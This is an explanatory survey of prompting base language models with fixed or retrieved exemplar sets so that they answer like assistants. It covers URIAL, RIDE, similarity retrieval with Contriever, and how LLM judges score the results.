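# Fixed and retrieved exemplar sets for prompting base language models

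## How exemplars make a base model answer like an assistant

A base model is a language model that has been pretrained but has had no instruction tuning or preference training. During pretraining, the model learns one task from a very large body of text: predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far. Developers turn base models into chat assistants by training them further on pairs of instructions and good responses (instruction tuning) and on judgements about which responses people prefer (preference training).

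A developer can get assistant-like answers from a base model without the expense of changing its weights. The developer places a few example queries, each with its answer, before the user's query and lets the model continue the text. Each example query with its answer is called an exemplar, or a "demonstration" in much of the literature. The exemplars can be a fixed set shared by every query or a retrieved set that software selects for each query.

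### What a base model does with a bare query

According to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word of internet text, not to safely do what a user wants. In the announcement's sample output, GPT-3 responded to the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences" with four similar requests, about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution, instead of an explanation.

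When a base model doesn't answer a question, its output may still be a reasonable continuation of a web page. Han (2023) points out in *In-Context Alignment* that a page may list a question among related questions without answering any of them. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) write that base models tend to repeat the question, invent extra questions, add background to the question, or answer it incoherently or unhelpfully.

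A base model often has the relevant knowledge even when it doesn't answer like an assistant. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) compared the base model LLaMA-13B with Vicuna-13B, a version they had fine-tuned on conversations. LLaMA scored 47.0 and Vicuna 52.1 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but on open-ended questions marked out of 10, LLaMA scored 2.61 and Vicuna 6.39.

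Not all newer base models behave this way, because a model called "base" may have been trained on more than plain text. Many developers now add a phase called midtraining between pretraining and post-training. According to *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025), the data for this phase often include text in instruction format. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave six base models 500 maths problems with no framing and used another model to sort the outputs into answers and continuations. The Qwen2.5 models answered every time. DeepSeek-V3-Base, which Liu and colleagues call "nearly pure", answered least often. It and the Llama model answered more often when the prompt described a conversation between a user and an assistant.

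In the same experiments, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% across five maths benchmarks when given the bare question, but 23.8% with four exemplars in the prompt. Liu and colleagues suspect that its pretraining data already contained questions and answers joined together. If so, the gains from exemplars measured on the base models of 2023 may not carry over to models pretrained on such data.

### Answering by example

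In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. The table shows two prompts for the moon-landing query, each with two illustrative exemplars that are shorter than real ones.

| Part of the prompt | With a fixed set | With a retrieved set |
|---|---|---|
| Exemplar 1, query | What are some common types of renewable energy? | Explain to a child how a rocket gets into space. |
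| Exemplar 1, answer | The most common are solar, wind and water power. All three draw on sources that nature keeps refilling. | A rocket burns fuel and pushes hot gas down very hard. That push sends the rocket up. |
| Exemplar 2, query | How should I apologise to a colleague? | Who was the first person on the moon? |
| Exemplar 2, answer | Keep it short and specific. Name what you did, and offer to put it right. | Neil Armstrong. |
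| User's query | Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences. | Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences. |
| Last line | The label "Answer", with nothing after it | The label "Answer", with nothing after it |

When the model reaches the last line, the text already contains two queries, each followed by an answer, so the most likely continuation is a third answer in a similar style. The retrieved set includes an answer written for a child, which the fixed set lacks, but it also includes a two-word answer, and the model may copy that brevity.

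The labels have to be ordinary text. Instruction-tuned models receive their input in a chat template, which uses special tokens to mark where each speaker begins, and a base model may never have learned what those tokens mean. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), chat-formatted prompts made Qwen3-1.7B-Base produce gibberish, so the experiment had to use a plain request to answer the question instead. Researchers still write conversations out as plain text for base models. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) uses prompts that consist of the dialogue so far and end with the name of the next speaker. Base models also tend to keep writing after the answer. The model may well continue the pattern with a new query, so Han cut off the output as soon as the label for a new question appeared.

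In symbols, let q be the user's query and let E = ((x₁, y₁), …, (xₖ, yₖ)) be the fixed set, where each x is an example query and each y its answer. The response r is a sample from the model π with weights θ:

r ~ π_θ( · | E, q)

The model draws r one token at a time, and each token depends on E, on q and on the part of r that already exists. For a retrieved set, let D be the pool, meaning the collection of query-answer pairs on offer, and let R be the rule that picks from it:

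r ~ π_θ( · | R(q; D), q)

Both lines use the same model and weights. E is the same for every user, while R(q; D) changes with q.

A handful of examples may be enough because fine-tuning mostly changes the style of a model's responses. Lin and colleagues took responses from Llama-2-7b-chat, a fine-tuned model, and checked how its base version ranked the chat model's token at every position. Across 1,000 examples, that token was ranked first by the base model at 77.7% of positions and in the top three at 92.2%. Disagreements clustered near the start of the response and on stylistic words, such as "However" and "Thank", and words used in refusals. Given the opening "Thank you for asking! The", a base model could continue with a fluent answer. This evidence is suggestive, but the test somewhat overstates how well the base model does. At each position, the base model is given the chat model's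 text up to that point, so its own early errors can't compound.

*Take Off the Training Wheels Progressive In-Context Learning for Effective Alignment* (2025) studies the same question by examining the model's internal representations. Its experiments suggest that the model condenses the task into its representation of the separator between query and answer, and that the exemplars are not always needed for the whole response. Both findings are consistent with the idea that exemplars mainly help the model start its answer in the right way.

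Exemplars do not usually make a base model perform as well as its fine-tuned version. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) applied URIAL, the fixed prompt that Lin and colleagues designed, to several base models, and the fine-tuned version scored higher in most cases.

### Choosing exemplars anew for each query

The pool can be large. Han drew on 9,716 pairs and Lin and colleagues on about 800,000, so the rule R needs a quick way to tell which stored queries resemble the new one. The usual tool is an encoder, a neural network that turns a text into a vector, which is a list of numbers. That vector is the text's embedding. Training arranges the vectors so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions, and cosine similarity measures how nearly two vectors u and v do so:

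cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Top-k retrieval computes this score between the user's query and every query in the pool, then takes the k highest. For the moon-landing query, a stored question about rockets would normally outrank one about renewable energy. The score doesn't measure whether the stored answer is correct or well written. Because each stored query is scored separately, the chosen exemplars can also include near copies of each other.

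Retrieval also prevents the server from reusing computation across prompts. As a transformer (the standard design for language models) reads a prompt, it computes "keys" and "values" for each token, which later tokens draw on. If many prompts begin with the same text, such as a fixed exemplar set, the server can store the keys and values for that text and reuse them, a technique known as prefix caching. A retrieved set gives each prompt a different opening, which the model has to process from scratch.

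The question is whether choosing exemplars to suit each query works better than choosing them once with care. Retrieval can supply an example on the right subject or in the right register, and sometimes a useful fact. The advantage of a fixed set is that one person can write, check and polish its three answers in an afternoon, which nobody will do for a retrieval pool of 800,000.

### How researchers score the answers

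Open-ended requests have no single correct response, so most of the comparisons use an LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares answers in place of human raters. Four measures appear repeatedly in these comparisons.

- **MT-Bench**, from Zheng and colleagues, has 80 questions in eight categories such as writing, coding and maths. Each has two turns, and the second follows up on the first, for instance by asking for a rewrite under some constraint. GPT-4 marks each turn on a scale of 1 to 10, and the score is the average over all 160 turns.
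- **just-eval-instruct**, from Lin and colleagues, has 1,000 prompts. GPT-4 rates the answers to 800 of them from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement. The other 200 are harmful or provocative requests, and ChatGPT rates those answers for safety alone, also from 1 to 5. The overall average weights the six aspects equally, so safety makes up a sixth of it.
- **AlpacaEval** has 805 instructions. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, describe how a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with a baseline model's answer and gives the probability that it prefers the former. The average of those probabilities is the win rate, and a model that merely equals the baseline gets 50%.
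- **Other pairwise win rates** follow the same idea with a different opponent or set of prompts. Han used 300 prompts and pitted each model against text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. Win rates against different opponents are not comparable.

The yardsticks overlap. Half of the prompts in just-eval-instruct come from AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, so agreement between them is weaker confirmation than it looks.

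LLM judges agree with people fairly well. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 agreed with human experts in 85% of comparisons, and the experts agreed with each other in 81%, counting only cases where both sides picked a winner. With ties included, the figures fell to 66% and 63%. On just-eval-instruct, Lin and colleagues found 87.8% agreement between people's pairwise choices and the judge's.

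But judges tend to favour long, polished answers. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and padded each with a reworded copy of the list. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 rated the padded version higher in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 in only 8.7%. GPT-4 can still favour longer answers, however. One model's AlpacaEval win rate was 22.9% when Dubois and colleagues told it to be concise and 64.3% when they told it to give as much detail as possible. To correct for this, they fitted a regression that predicts the judge's preference from the model's identity, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, then set the length difference to zero. The resulting length-controlled win rate for the same model ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The requested length can still affect the corrected rate, which varied between 23% and 29% for one model in *Following Length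 Constraints in Instructions* (2024).

Later judges differ more over length than over formatting. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judges on pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with markdown headings and lists. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose markdown minus the share in which it chose prose. Four judges scored between 0.40 and 0.76, and GPT-4o scored 0.10. On a subsample of 30 pairs, two human annotators chose markdown only 57% of the time. On length, the Gemini and Llama judges favoured the longer answer, GPT-4o was neutral and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the shorter. The study is small and has a single author, but the gap on formatting is wide.

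Judges can also miss errors. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials on maths questions, and in 3 of 20 when it had a reference solution. The judge prompt for just-eval-instruct includes no reference solution, so its factuality score depends on GPT-4's own knowledge.

These biases matter when choosing between fixed and retrieved exemplars, because a base model tends to copy the length and layout of the answers in its prompt. Whoever writes a fixed set can use the style that judges reward, while a retrieved set has whatever style the pool has. A fixed set may therefore score higher partly because of its formatting, regardless of how well its exemplars suit the query. Scoring each aspect separately only partly helps, since "depth" and "engagement" reward detail and a friendly tone by definition. Lin and colleagues report the average answer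 length beside each score, so readers can check whether the higher-scoring method also produced longer answers.

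## Building one exemplar set for every query

The same few exemplars in a fixed set have to work for every query, whether it asks for a cake recipe, the answer to a maths problem or help with a crime. The developer therefore has to decide what the exemplars should cover and how many to include, and can either write them by hand or search a dataset for them.

Fixed assistant prompts existed before URIAL (2023). *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) used one with 14 exemplars and about 7,000 tokens, according to Lin and colleagues. The prompt was meant for context distillation, which trains a model to respond without the prompt as it would with it. URIAL is about a seventh as long and involves no training.

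### What URIAL contains

URIAL begins with a system text, which gives general instructions before the exemplars. The first lines describe the layout as a list of conversations between a human and an AI assistant, with each query under one heading and each response under another. Lin and colleagues adapted the rest from the system prompt of Llama-2-chat. These instructions call for helpful, honest and well-structured answers in an engaging tone, prohibit harmful or false content, and allow the assistant to decline controversial topics.

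Three exemplars follow, and each covers a different kind of request.

- **A harmful request.** The user asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole money. The answer refuses plainly, then suggests talking to someone or going to the authorities.
- **Role-play and advice.** The user casts the assistant as a detective who wants a confession without violating the suspect's rights. The answer lists lawful techniques and warns against coercion. This request touches on a sensitive subject but still deserves a full answer.
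- **A factual question.** The user asks for common types of renewable energy, and the answer describes five.

Lin and colleagues rewrote the answers in the style of ChatGPT, with a greeting, a numbered list where one fits, and a friendly closing. If the conversation continues, the developer adds each earlier exchange to the prompt as another exemplar. The system text and exemplars together total 1,011 tokens, or 671 words.

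Later researchers used the name URIAL for prompts with different exemplars. *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a version from Lin and colleagues' code repository. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao and colleagues) includes another, whose system text lists kinds of task and has no safety rules.

| Version | Refusal exemplar | Other exemplars |
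|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Torturing a friend | Interrogating a suspect; renewable energy |
| Huang and colleagues | Torturing a friend | Renewable energy; deep-frying a turkey |
| Zhao and colleagues | None | Renewable energy; an arithmetic problem; deep-frying a turkey |

A safety score for one version therefore doesn't carry over to the others.

### Which parts of the prompt matter

Huang and colleagues removed parts of URIAL in every combination and tested what was left on the base Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They used 200 prompts from just-eval-instruct, half of them safety prompts, and GPT-4o judged the responses. The table gives average scores out of 5 for five of the eight combinations. "Headings" means the markdown layout that separates queries from answers.

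| Prompt | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare query | 1.91 | 2.05 | 2.12 |
| Headings only | 2.60 | 2.83 | 2.98 |
| Headings and system text | 3.25 | 3.55 | 3.81 |
| Headings and exemplars | 4.30 | 4.48 | 4.79 |
| Headings, system text and exemplars | 4.19 | 4.46 | 4.83 |

The exemplars make by far the largest difference. With them, the 7B model's worst score was 4.19, higher than the 70B model's best score without them. Once the exemplars are in place, the system text hardly changes the average but shifts the balance between aspects. When Huang and colleagues added the system text to the plain-text version of the prompt on the 7B model, safety rose from 4.17 to 5.00 and helpfulness fell from 4.36 to 4.25. The 70B model showed no such trade-off.

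A system text without exemplars can also produce empty answers. This happened on 161 of the 200 prompts when the 70B model received the system text in plain text with no exemplars, because the model responded by repeating the label for a new query, and the software cuts the output at that label.

Zhao and colleagues reached a similar conclusion on MT-Bench. They tested every subset of their three exemplars on Mistral-7B-v0.2, with and without the system text. Scores on the first turn rose as they added exemplars, and the system text made no clear difference.

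They then tested what the model takes from an exemplar by breaking the link between queries and answers. The table shows first-turn scores out of 10 with three exemplars.

| Exemplars in the prompt | Mistral-7B-v0.2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Queries without answers | 5.90 | 4.48 |
| Answers without queries | 6.94 | 6.83 |
| The same answers, each under the wrong query | 5.04 | 5.69 |
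| Answers to other queries of the same category | 6.24 | 6.26 |
| Answers to queries of a different category | 4.13 | 3.73 |
| Correct pairs | 6.99 | 6.95 |

Answers alone did almost as well as complete pairs, so with three exemplars the model seems to learn mainly what a good answer looks like. Mismatched pairs did worse than no exemplars in nearly every case, presumably because they show the model that an answer doesn't have to address its question. The damage can grow with the number of exemplars. With six exemplars and the answers shifted by one place, Llama-3.1-8B scored 2.13 on a scale that starts at 1.

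These results differ from earlier findings on simpler tasks. In 2022, Min and colleagues found that exemplars with random labels barely hurt performance on classification and multiple-choice questions. The possible answers in those tasks are few and short, so even a wrong label shows the model the right kind of output. Pairing a question about renewable energy with an answer about turkey frying doesn't show the model what kind of answer the question needs.

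Small changes in wording can matter too. Huang and colleagues kept URIAL's three queries but replaced the answers with GPT-4's. The 7B model's average fell from 4.19 to 3.84, mostly because safety dropped from 4.97 to 3.50. GPT-4's answer to the torture query discouraged revenge at length but never refused. Adding URIAL's refusal, "However, I cannot assist with that request", raised safety from 3.50 to 3.88 on the 7B model and from 3.84 to 4.36 on the 13B model, so the missing refusal explains only part of the loss. The 70B model scored above 4.9 with or without the refusal, and most of its configurations did slightly better with GPT-4's answers than with URIAL's.

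### How many exemplars to include

Lin and colleagues tried URIAL with one, three and eight exemplars, which come to 543, 1,011 and 2,026 tokens. The one-exemplar version keeps only the question about renewable energy, while the eight-exemplar version adds one exemplar each for maths, coding, poetry, a procedure and safety.

On Llama-2-7B, going from three exemplars to eight raised safety from 4.29 to 4.97 and lowered every other aspect. Helpfulness fell from 4.22 to 4.08 and depth from 3.88 to 3.68. The average still rose from 4.33 to 4.37, but only because of the safety score. On Mistral-7B, the average barely changed, from 4.63 to 4.62. Llama-2-70B scored 4.62 with one exemplar and 4.74 with three. Lin and colleagues recommend three as a compromise between quality and cost.

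Zhao and colleagues tested much larger sets on models with longer context windows. They drew exemplars at random from SkillMix, a dataset of 4,000 query-answer pairs that language models generated by combining skills such as "developing training programs" and "digital proficiency". Mistral-7B-v0.2 had room for 50 exemplars and Llama-3.1-8B for 250. First-turn scores on MT-Bench improved until the sets reached between 10 and 30 exemplars, then levelled off. Llama-3.1-8B's scores declined slightly beyond 100.

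Performance plateaus in the same way on AlpacaEval 2.0. Llama-3.1-8B had a length-controlled win rate of 3.0% with no exemplars, 11.6% with three, 15.1% with ten and 15.5% with fifty. On tasks such as translation and classification, by contrast, results can keep improving with hundreds of exemplars. Zhao and colleagues suspect that exemplars can convey a response style but give too weak a signal for the model to learn much more from a large number of them.

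A developer who has a few dozen good exemplars could also fine-tune on them. Zhao and colleagues compared the two options using the same SkillMix pairs. On Mistral-7B-v0.2, prompting and fine-tuning gave almost identical first-turn scores with up to 50 pairs. On Llama-3.1-8B, prompting did better with 3 to 30 pairs, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000 pairs to catch up with the best prompt. Fine-tuning did much better on second turns, even though its training pairs were also single exchanges.

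Zhao and colleagues measured how far URIAL and fine-tuning each shifted Mistral-7B-v0.2's next-token probabilities on 25 SkillMix answers. URIAL shifted them for the first few tokens, after which the difference dropped to about zero. Fine-tuning, even on three pairs, shifted them throughout the answer. This supports the idea that exemplars mainly help the model start its answer in the right way.

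### Choosing by hand, at random or by search

Lin and colleagues chose their exemplars by hand, but the particular choice may not matter much. When they swapped in a different trio on Mistral-7B, the average score went from 4.63 to 4.64. However, they tested only one alternative, which they had also chosen themselves.

In a harder test, Zhao and colleagues sampled exemplars at random. Three random SkillMix exemplars matched URIAL on first turns with Mistral-7B-v0.2 and did better on average with Llama-3.1-8B. On AlpacaEval 2.0, random SkillMix trios won 12.5% of comparisons with Mistral and 11.6% with Llama, against 8.2% and 7.3% for URIAL. Part of that lead may come from a shared style, because GPT-4 Turbo helped to generate SkillMix and is also the AlpacaEval 2.0 baseline. Random trios from another dataset, Evol-Instruct, scored below URIAL on MT-Bench. Developers seem able to use almost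 any exemplars from a good dataset but need to choose more carefully from a weaker one.

#### Adding exemplars one at a time

Zhao and colleagues also searched for exemplars that would improve URIAL. Their method is a greedy search, which makes the best available choice at each step and never revisits it:

1. Draw 100 random candidates from SkillMix.
2. Add each candidate to URIAL in turn as a fourth exemplar, and run the resulting prompt on MT-Bench.
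3. Keep the candidate with the highest first-turn score.
4. Repeat for a fifth and a sixth exemplar, considering only candidates that scored above a threshold.

The first round alone requires generating and judging 8,000 answers, 80 for each candidate. To save money, Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo as the judge during the search and GPT-4 for the final scores.

| Prompt | Llama-3.1-8B, MT-Bench first turn | Llama-3.1-8B, AlpacaEval 2.0 | Mistral-7B-v0.2, MT-Bench first turn | Mistral-7B-v0.2, AlpacaEval 2.0 |
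|---|---|---|---|---|
| URIAL | 6.95 | 7.28% | 7.00 | 8.22% |
| One more exemplar | 7.61 | 8.61% | 7.52 | 7.53% |
| Two more | 7.77 | 8.16% | 7.47 | 7.78% |
| Three more | 7.81 | 8.19% | 7.43 | 8.55% |

Most of the improvement on MT-Bench came from the first added exemplar, which was enough to match the best result from adding exemplars at random. But the search chose its exemplars using the same 80 questions that produced the final score, so the MT-Bench gains are probably inflated. The gains on AlpacaEval 2.0, which the search did not use, are small, and for Mistral two of the three prompts did worse than plain URIAL.

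The prompts don't transfer reliably between models either. Zhao and colleagues ran a second search for Mistral-7B-v0.2, over Evol-Instruct, and tried the results on Mixtral-8x22B. The first-turn score was 8.28 with no extra exemplars, 8.36 with one, 7.79 with two and 8.58 with three. They suggest that the best exemplars depend on a model's pretraining, which might also explain why URIAL does worse on models that Lin and colleagues didn't have when they designed it.

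#### Ranking by value impact

Hua, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *RIDE*, first score each candidate separately and then search for a good combination. They call the score "value impact", and it measures how much a single exemplar changes the model's answers. For a candidate exemplar c and an aspect v, such as depth or safety, the value impact is:

δ̄(c, v) = (1 / |Q|) · Σ_{q ∈ Q} [ v(P(q, c)) − v(P(q)) ]

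Here P(q) is the base model's answer to query q, and P(q, c) is its answer with exemplar c in the prompt. An LLM judge scores both answers on aspect v, and the formula averages the difference over a set of queries Q. If the judge rates an answer's depth at 2 without the exemplar and 4 with it, that query contributes +2 to the average. Hua and colleagues used 50 prompts from just-eval-instruct for Q and kept them out of the later tests.

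The candidates came from UltraChat, a large set of general conversations, and SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests for testing refusals. No candidate was best at everything, so a set needs exemplars that complement each other. An exemplar about making coffee in a French press raised clarity by 0.85 but lowered engagement by 0.70. One that declined to write insults about a classmate raised safety by 1.95 but engagement by only 0.04.

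Hua and colleagues kept the 20 best candidates from each source, had GPT-4o rewrite their answers, and looked for the best sets of three. Forty candidates allow 9,880 trios, and scoring each trio would take 50 answers, so the search builds sets in stages and drops unpromising branches early.

The best set had two factual exemplars and one refusal, much like URIAL. Its value impact, averaged over the six aspects, was 1.53. To test the ranking, Hua and colleagues repeated the process with 20 random candidates from each source and got 1.43. Ranking helped, but rewriting and searching account for most of the gain. They credit the search for the large gap between their final sets and a set of three top-ranked exemplars, but those three apparently kept their original wording, so some of the gap may come from rewriting.

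On the rest of just-eval-instruct, scores were slightly higher than URIAL's with Mistral-7B (4.60 against 4.50) and Llama-2-7B (4.16 against 4.15), and slightly lower with OLMo-7B (3.48 against 3.51). Hua and colleagues had to cut some of the exemplars to fit OLMo's short context window.

A set with three factual exemplars and no refusal did better on benchmarks that don't test safety. With Mistral-7B, it scored 6.74 on MT-Bench, against 6.46 for URIAL, but its safety score on just-eval-instruct was only 4.13, against 4.89. Hua and colleagues argue that the higher ratings reflect better content rather than longer answers. The evidence for this set is mixed, because its answers to AlpacaEval prompts averaged 277 words with Mistral-7B, compared with 197 for URIAL.

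### Second turns and exact instructions

Lin and colleagues found that URIAL could beat fine-tuning. On just-eval-instruct, Mistral-7B scored 4.63 with URIAL, and its fine-tuned version, Mistral-7B-Instruct, scored 4.44. Human annotators also compared the two on 100 prompts. They preferred URIAL in 20.0% of cases and the fine-tuned model in 8.9%, and called the rest ties.

On MT-Bench, the comparison looks worse for URIAL, particularly with stronger models. The table shows some of the results in Zhao and colleagues' paper.

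| Model | URIAL, first turn | URIAL, second turn | Fine-tuned, first turn | Fine-tuned, second turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 | 5.86 | 7.31 | 6.39 |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 6.61 | 7.37 | 7.03 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 5.09 | 8.96 | 8.51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 5.31 | 8.27 | 7.73 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 5.04 | 8.96 | 9.03 |

URIAL wins the first turn only on Mistral-7B-v0.1 and Llama-2-70B, two of the models Lin and colleagues used. The largest gaps are on the second turn. URIAL's exemplars are all single exchanges, so none of them shows how an assistant handles a follow-up. Adding more single exchanges lowers the second-turn score further, eventually below that of the base model with no exemplars.

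Exemplars with a second turn improve second-turn scores. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o write a follow-up question and answer for each of URIAL's exemplars, which raised the second-turn score from 5.31 to 6.44 on Llama-3.1-8B but only from 5.55 to 5.68 on Mistral-7B-v0.2. Keeping URIAL unchanged and adding three two-turn exemplars from SkillMix in a separately labelled group raised the scores to 6.71 and 6.31, respectively. Six such exemplars were no better than three, and both models remained well behind their fine-tuned versions.

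Fixed exemplars also do little to help a model follow instructions with exact requirements, such as a word limit, even if its answers sound like an assistant's. IF-Eval is a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, so its scores don't depend on an LLM judge. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the base Llama-2-7B averaged 26.5% with no exemplars and 20.6% with URIAL, while the chat version reached 41.5%. With the 70B model, URIAL made almost no difference (31.1% compared with 30.9%).

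URIAL kept more of the base model's factual knowledge than fine-tuning did. On Natural Questions, a test of short factual answers, the 70B base model scored 42.2 with no exemplars, 34.3 with URIAL and 29.4 after fine-tuning for chat. Huang and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if the right fact appeared in its first sentence. Assistant-style answers often begin with a greeting, so some of the apparent loss may come from the fact appearing later in the answer.

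### The effect of decoding settings

Some of URIAL's apparent success comes from how the software picks each token. The main setting is temperature. At 0 the model always takes its most likely next token, and higher values allow less likely ones. Another setting, the repetition penalty, makes tokens that have already appeared less likely to appear again. Lin and colleagues used a temperature of 0 and report a penalty of 1.1, although their code for MT-Bench sets it to 1.15. MT-Bench's own defaults vary the temperature by topic and apply no penalty.

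Zhao and colleagues ran Mistral-7B-v0.2 with the settings from that code but no exemplars. It scored 6.61 on first turns, compared with 7.00 for the same model with URIAL. The score depended heavily on the temperature without exemplars but stayed about the same under almost every setting with URIAL. The fine-tuned model's score was steady throughout. Exemplars therefore make a base model less sensitive to its settings, but a comparison that uses carefully chosen settings only for the model with exemplars will exaggerate their benefit.

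Good settings alone aren't enough for some base models and tests. Huang and colleagues also used a temperature of 0, but their Llama-2 models scored only about 2 out of 5 on bare queries. On AlpacaEval 2.0, with the same settings, Mistral-7B-v0.2 won 2.9% of comparisons with no exemplars and 12.0% with one. Llama-3.1-8B, from 2024, is the newest base model in any of these experiments.

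## Retrieving exemplars by embedding similarity

Instead of using a fixed set, one can retrieve exemplars for each query. The simplest method uses an existing encoder and requires no training. Han tested this method on Llama-2.

### The procedure

Han built the pool from the opening prompts of 9,716 conversations in OpenAssistant, a public collection. Han paired each prompt with a new answer from GPT-3.5, partly to make the style of the answers more consistent. The rest of the procedure has seven steps.

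1. Encode every query in the pool as a vector. Han encoded only the queries, not the answers.
2. Save the vectors in an index that links each one to its query and answer. The developer repeats these first two steps only when the pool changes.
3. When a user sends a query, encode it with the same encoder.
4. Compare the new vector with the stored ones and rank the stored queries from most to least similar.
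5. Work down the ranking and add exemplars until the prompt runs out of room. Llama-2 can read 4,096 tokens, and Han set aside 3,000 for exemplars and about 1,000 for the answer. The software skips any exemplar of more than 500 tokens and stops at the first one that would exceed the budget.
6. Put the chosen exemplars in order. Han placed the most similar one last, right before the user's query.
7. Add the user's query and the label for an answer, then let the base model continue the text.

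Suppose the budget is 1,200 tokens and the five closest matches are as follows.

| Rank | Similarity | Length in tokens | Decision | Tokens used so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 420 | Use | 420 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 610 | Skip (over 500) | 420 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 380 | Use | 800 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 300 | Use | 1,100 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 250 | Stop (total would be 1,350) | 1,100 |

The prompt then contains the fourth match, the third, the first and finally the user's query.

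The second-best match drops out only because it is too long. The length limit makes room for more exemplars, but it also removes every long answer from the pool, so a user who asks for an essay will get exemplars with much shorter answers. The fourth match is much less similar than the others and is included because there is space for it. Han's rule has no minimum similarity, so a query unlike anything in the pool still gets a full set of exemplars.

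### What the encoder treats as similar

Han used an encoder called Contriever, which Izacard, Caron and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised Dense Information Retrieval with Contrastive Learning*, built for finding documents. Contriever is a version of BERT, an earlier transformer that reads text but doesn't generate it. It produces a vector for each token and averages them into one vector for the whole text. The similarity score is the dot product of two such vectors:

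s(q, x) = f(q) · f(x)

Here f is the encoder, q is the new query and x is a stored one. The dot product equals the cosine when both vectors have length 1. Otherwise, longer vectors also get higher scores.

The encoder processes q and x separately, so the developer can encode the pool in advance. A network that took both texts as input together could compare them in more detail, but it would have to process the whole pool again for every new query.

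Izacard and colleagues trained Contriever without any human labels. They cut two random passages out of the same document and treated them as a matching pair, and they used passages from other documents as non-matches. For a passage q, its partner x⁺ and non-matching passages x₁ to xₙ, the training minimises this loss:

L = −log [ exp(s(q, x⁺)/τ) / ( exp(s(q, x⁺)/τ) + Σᵢ exp(s(q, xᵢ)/τ) ) ]

The constant τ controls how sharply the loss responds to differences in score. The loss is small when the pair of passages from one document scores much higher than pairs from different documents.

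Contriever was trained to match pairs of random passages from the same document, so it learned to recognise texts that could come from one document. Such texts usually share a topic and often share words, especially since the two passages can overlap. Contriever was not trained to judge whether two requests need the same kind of answer, or whether including one answer in the prompt would help a model write another.

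### How much retrieval added

Han's test prompts included creative writing, open-ended questions and brainstorming. The model answered each prompt five times, and GPT-4 judged the answers against those of text-davinci-003.

| Base model | Exemplars | Average number | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | None | 0 | 11.4% |
| Llama-2-13B | Random | 10.8 | 62.9% |
| Llama-2-13B | Retrieved | 9.4 | 78.4% |
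| Llama-2-70B | Retrieved | 9.4 | 88.5% |
| Llama-1-13B | Retrieved, 1,000-token budget | 3.2 | 36.7% |

Random exemplars raise the 13B model's win rate by 51.5 points, and choosing exemplars by similarity adds another 15.5. The experiments with random fixed sets also suggest that random exemplars supply most of the gain. The extra gain from retrieval is still much larger than the variation between repeated runs, which was about two points.

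With retrieved exemplars, the 13B base model came close to some fine-tuned models. Guanaco-13B, a version of Llama-1 fine-tuned on about 9,000 OpenAssistant examples, won 76.9% of its comparisons, and Llama-2-chat-13B won 84.1%. The gap was larger against a stronger opponent, the June 2023 version of ChatGPT. The base model won or drew 38.0% of those comparisons, and Llama-2-chat-13B won or drew 58.0%.

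Some of the 15.5 points may come from the exemplars' length rather than their relevance. Fewer retrieved exemplars than random ones fitted into the same 3,000 tokens, so the retrieved ones were probably about 15% longer on average. Longer exemplars tend to produce longer answers, which GPT-4 can favour. Han's experiment also didn't compare retrieved exemplars with a carefully written fixed set. Lin and colleagues later made that comparison with a much larger pool.

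### Nearest neighbours for GPT-3

The method predates its use for chat. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?* after noticing how much GPT-3's results depended on the exemplars in its prompt. The model's accuracy at classifying film reviews as positive or negative ranged from 86.9% to 95.8% across five random sets of exemplars.

They first checked whether similarity mattered. For 100 questions from Natural Questions, they gave GPT-3 either the 10 most similar training questions with their answers or the 10 least similar. GPT-3 answered 46.0% correctly with the most similar exemplars and 31.0% with the least similar. They then compared the most similar exemplars with random ones on full datasets, using two versions of an encoder called RoBERTa. One had only general pretraining, and the other had further training on judging how sentences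 relate in meaning. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Exemplars | Natural Questions | Web Questions | TriviaQA | Film reviews (IMDB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 28.6 | 41.0 | 59.2 | 88.0 |
| Neighbours, general encoder | 40.0 | 47.7 | 57.5 | 92.0 |
| Neighbours, sentence-comparison encoder | 41.6 | 50.2 | 62.4 | 90.2 |

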